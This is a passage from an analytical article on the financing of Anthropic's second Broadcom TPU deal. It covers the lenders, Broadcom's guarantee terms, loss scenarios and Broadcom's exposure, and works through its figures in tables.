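Lenders were turning down much smaller deals at the time. Morgan Stanley was reportedly struggling to sell about $300 million of asset-backed bonds for a Kansas City data center run by the neocloud Lambda, even after roughly doubling the yield. The Anthropic deal was about 200 times as large, and Broadcom's guarantee is probably the main reason it found lenders.

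### Which money the lenders have committed

Bank of America, Citi and Morgan Stanley are arranging the senior debt. Two people familiar with the deal put it at about $43.5 billion, according to KSL's *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion*, a Reuters story. That leaves about $19.5 billion of the $63 billion as junior debt. Other reports put the senior debt at $42 billion and the junior debt at $18 billion, for a total of $60 billion.

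Blackstone has promised $9 billion of the junior debt. The companies' joint release, *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (Broadcom, 2026), calls Blackstone the only provider of the "committed portion" of that debt. This implies that the rest, about $9 billion to $10.5 billion, had no committed lender at the announcement. If so, firm commitments came to about $52 billion, and the SPV still had to raise the remainder.

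The deal therefore bound the main lenders in October but was far from complete. Broadcom filed a notice with US regulators the next day under the heading for new financial obligations, according to AiSeek's *Broadcom filing follows a $63 billion financing plan for Anthropic AI capacity* (2026). Chip deliveries start in 2027.

The banks plan to sell about $21 billion of the senior debt as investment-grade bonds, possibly as early as the first quarter of 2027. The bonds would run for about five years and repay principal in installments.

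Until then, the banks bear the risk that interest rates rise, because they have agreed to cap the SPV's interest rate. Suppose the cap is 6% and bond investors want 7% by the time of the sale. Five-year bonds repaid in equal yearly payments would then sell for about 97.3 cents on the dollar, and the banks would lose about $560 million on $21 billion. If investors wanted 8%, the loss would be about $1.1 billion. The banks could instead keep the loans and wait, but they would then have less room to lend to others.

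### What Broadcom promised this time

Broadcom described its new guarantee in a regulatory filing that week. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom has to pay the difference between 72.5% of the outstanding lease amount and what the racks sell for. Broadcom considers this unlikely.

The 72.5% figure may explain why some reports gave $60 billion and others $63 billion. The $43.5 billion of senior debt is exactly 72.5% of $60 billion, so the lease may cover $60 billion of equipment, with the other $3 billion going to fees, reserves or other costs. Neither the release nor the press reports break down the total.

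For example, Anthropic might default when the outstanding lease amount is $40 billion. Broadcom would have to bring the proceeds up to $29 billion. If the senior lenders are owed that $29 billion and the junior lenders the other $11 billion, the results are as follows:

| Racks sell for ($bn) | Broadcom pays ($bn) | Senior lenders get ($bn) | Junior lenders get ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19 | 29 | 0 |
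| 20 | 9 | 29 | 0 |
| 29 | 0 | 29 | 0 |
| 35 | 0 | 29 | 6 |

As in June, the senior lenders rely on Broadcom, and the junior lenders rely on Anthropic and the chips. In August, Broadcom planned to guarantee only part of the senior debt, but in October it supported an amount equal to all of it. This increase may be the extra protection that Tan offered the banks.

### The two deals compared

Chang (2026), in *Anthropic offers Blackstone more than 10% return*, put the capacity of the second deal at about 1.5 gigawatts.

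| | June deal | October deal |
|---|---|---|
| Size | $34.5 billion | $63 billion |
| TPU capacity | 1 to 1.43 GW | About 1.5 GW |
| Cost per gigawatt | $24–35 billion | $42 billion |
| Riskiest debt | $4.5 billion | $18–19.5 billion |
| Yield on the riskiest debt | 8.5% | More than 10%, as a total return |
| Guarantor | Broadcom, up to $29 billion | Broadcom, about $43.5 billion |
| Buyers | Banks, Apollo, Blackstone, insurers and other institutions | Bank of America, Citi, Morgan Stanley and Blackstone; bond investors from 2027 |

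Apollo led the June deal and was in talks in August about the second, but the October release does not list it among the lead lenders.

The second deal costs at least a fifth more per gigawatt, and neither price includes the buildings. Some of the increase could come from newer chips that do more computing with the same power, and some from higher prices during the shortage. The cause matters to lenders because another tenant would pay more rent for better chips, but a shortage price could disappear before the loan is repaid. Lenders provided about $11 billion per gigawatt for Anthropic's five Fluidstack sites. If the new racks need similar buildings, chips and buildings together would require about $53 billion of financing per gigawatt, well above Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate of $41 billion for the full cost.

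Anthropic's rent will rise accordingly. Repaying $63 billion in equal yearly payments over five years, at an average interest rate of 8%, would cost about $15.8 billion a year. With the estimated $8.2 billion for the June chips, Anthropic would owe $24 billion a year once all the racks had arrived, or 35% of its annual revenue at the third quarter's pace.

### Why the riskiest debt costs more

Blackstone's return is at least 1.5 percentage points higher than the yield on the June B notes, or at least $135 million more a year on $9 billion. Part of the gap may come from how the two numbers are measured, because a "total return" can include an upfront fee. On a 9.5% loan repaid in equal payments over five years, a 2% fee would raise the lender's return to about 10.3%.

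The order of repayment explains little or none of the gap. In both deals, the junior lenders are repaid after the senior debt, which Broadcom guarantees. But senior debt made up a smaller share of the October deal, so the racks don't have to sell for as much before the junior lenders get something back. The table uses the 72.5% figure for October and assumes that each deal keeps its original proportions.

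| Sale price of the racks, as a share of all debt owed | June junior lenders recover | October junior lenders recover |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | Nothing | Nothing |
| 80% | Nothing | 27% |
| 90% | 23% | 64% |

On this measure alone, the October debt should have been cheaper. Anthropic was also a stronger tenant than in June because its revenue was higher and it was about to raise more cash by selling shares.

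Market conditions therefore probably account for most of the increase. The June estimates assumed a Treasury yield of about 4%, and the ten-year yield briefly passed 5.3% in mid-October. A rise of one percentage point in Treasury yields at this loan's maturity would explain two-thirds of a 1.5-point gap. Investors were also demanding higher yields for AI risk, as the discounts on junk-rated data-center bonds showed.

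The size of the deal probably mattered too, because the SPV needed about four times as much unguaranteed debt as in June, from investors who already had a lot of exposure to Anthropic. Blackstone could bargain for a high return because it was willing to provide about half of the junior debt while some of the banks were thinking of leaving.

### Bank of America's estimate of the losses

In August, Bank of America estimated that this kind of financing for Broadcom's customers could reach $370 billion by mid-2029. It put Broadcom's losses at about $42 billion if every customer defaulted and $10.5 billion if a quarter did.

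Relative to the debt, these figures are much lower than the $29 billion maximum on the June deal, which assumes the racks are worthless. Bank of America's estimate covers many deals and assumes that selling the racks would repay most of the debt. At the same loss rate, Broadcom would lose about $4 billion on the June deal.

How much the racks would have to fetch depends on how much of the debt Broadcom guarantees. The following table shows what a $42 billion loss implies if customers still owe the whole $370 billion when they default:

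| Share guaranteed | Guaranteed debt ($bn) | Racks sell for ($bn) | Recovery on all debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 370 | 328 | 89% |
| 87%, as in June | 322 | 280 | 76% |
| 72.5%, as in October | 268 | 226 | 61% |

If customers had already repaid some of the debt by then, the same loss would imply a lower recovery. With $250 billion still owed and 72.5% of it guaranteed, the racks would have to bring in about 56%.

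Even a 61% recovery looks optimistic if every customer defaults. In the earlier example of the June chips, where market rents fell by a third each year, a new tenant's rent could repay only 44% of the debt after two years. At that recovery rate, Broadcom would lose $104 billion to $158 billion on the full $370 billion, depending on which deal's share of guaranteed debt is used.

The $10.5 billion estimate is exactly a quarter of $42 billion, so Bank of America seems to have used the same recovery rate in both cases. But if one customer failed while the others were doing well, the others might pay a good price for its racks, and Broadcom could lose less than its share. If all of them failed, few buyers would be left, so the worst-case estimate is more likely to be too low than the other.

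Bank of America also earns money from these deals. It helped sell the June debt and was one of the lead lenders in October. Its analysts may have worked independently of its bankers, but a lender in the next deal would want its own estimate of what used TPUs are worth.

At the second deal's price of $42 billion per gigawatt, Bank of America's total of $370 billion would buy about 8.8 gigawatts of chips, less than half of the June platform's 20-gigawatt target. The bank therefore either expects the platform to fall well short of its target or assumes that customers will pay for many of the chips in other ways.

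### Broadcom's loan to Anthropic

Broadcom has also agreed to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion at 9% interest to lease its chips. This loan is separate from the senior debt that some reports put at $42 billion, and from Bank of America's estimated loss of the same size.

Anthropic's stock-market prospectus reportedly put its expected payments for leasing Broadcom's chips at more than $125.2 billion. The two deals could account for nearly all of that, since their estimated rent totals about $120 billion over five years. Google has promised Anthropic another $20 billion, which brings the two suppliers' funding to about half of the expected lease payments.

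If Anthropic uses Broadcom's loan to pay its rent, the SPV's lenders are safer, including the junior ones, but Broadcom takes on more risk. For example, if Anthropic borrowed $1 billion from Broadcom and used it to reduce the outstanding lease amount by $1 billion, the most Broadcom could owe under the October guarantee would fall by $725 million, while Anthropic's debt to Broadcom would rise by $1 billion. The SPV's lenders also have first claim on the racks, so Broadcom could not count on selling the racks to recover its loan.

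The loan could also delay the first sign of trouble for the SPV's lenders. If its revenue fell, Anthropic might keep paying the rent on time for a while with Broadcom's money.

Broadcom's chief financial officer, Amie Thuener, defended this kind of support on an earnings call in September. She said Broadcom was helping two leading AI labs "bridge the gap" between their current cash flow and the large upfront investments they had to make, according to SiliconANGLE. Bridging that gap is a good reason to lend if the labs' revenue keeps growing.

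### How much Broadcom can carry

The maximum guarantees on the two deals, $29 billion and about $43.5 billion, total about $72.5 billion, more than half of the $137 billion of guarantees that Moody's counted in September across the five hyperscalers. Broadcom is unlikely ever to owe the full sum, because Anthropic will be paying off the June chips while the October ones are still arriving. With the $42 billion loan, Broadcom could lose as much as $114.5 billion on one customer, before any recovery, if all three reached their limits together.

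Broadcom's profits are growing quickly enough to make the guarantees look affordable. Broadcom (2026) forecast revenue of about $34.8 billion for the quarter ending around the start of November, up 93% from a year earlier. It expected operating income, excluding certain costs, to be about 66% of revenue, or about $23 billion. At that rate, about nine and a half months of operating income would cover the maximum on both guarantees. 김 (2026) reports in *브로드컴 ② 430억달러 보증 부담에도 월가 "위험 제한적, 상승 여력 크다"* that Wall Street analysts called the risk from the new guarantee limited.

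But a growing part of that income depends on the customers whose debts Broadcom is guaranteeing. Tan expected AI revenue to double to $115 billion over the next year and double again the year after. If half of the $63 billion of equipment arrived in the first year, it would provide more than a quarter of that year's expected AI revenue.

KSL reported that Moody's called Broadcom one of the strongest large technology companies but warned that the risk would increase if the company supported several deals for AI labs in a short time. The two Anthropic deals came less than five months apart. Tan was considering similar guarantees for a second lab, which would spread the risk only if the two labs were unlikely to get into trouble at the same time.
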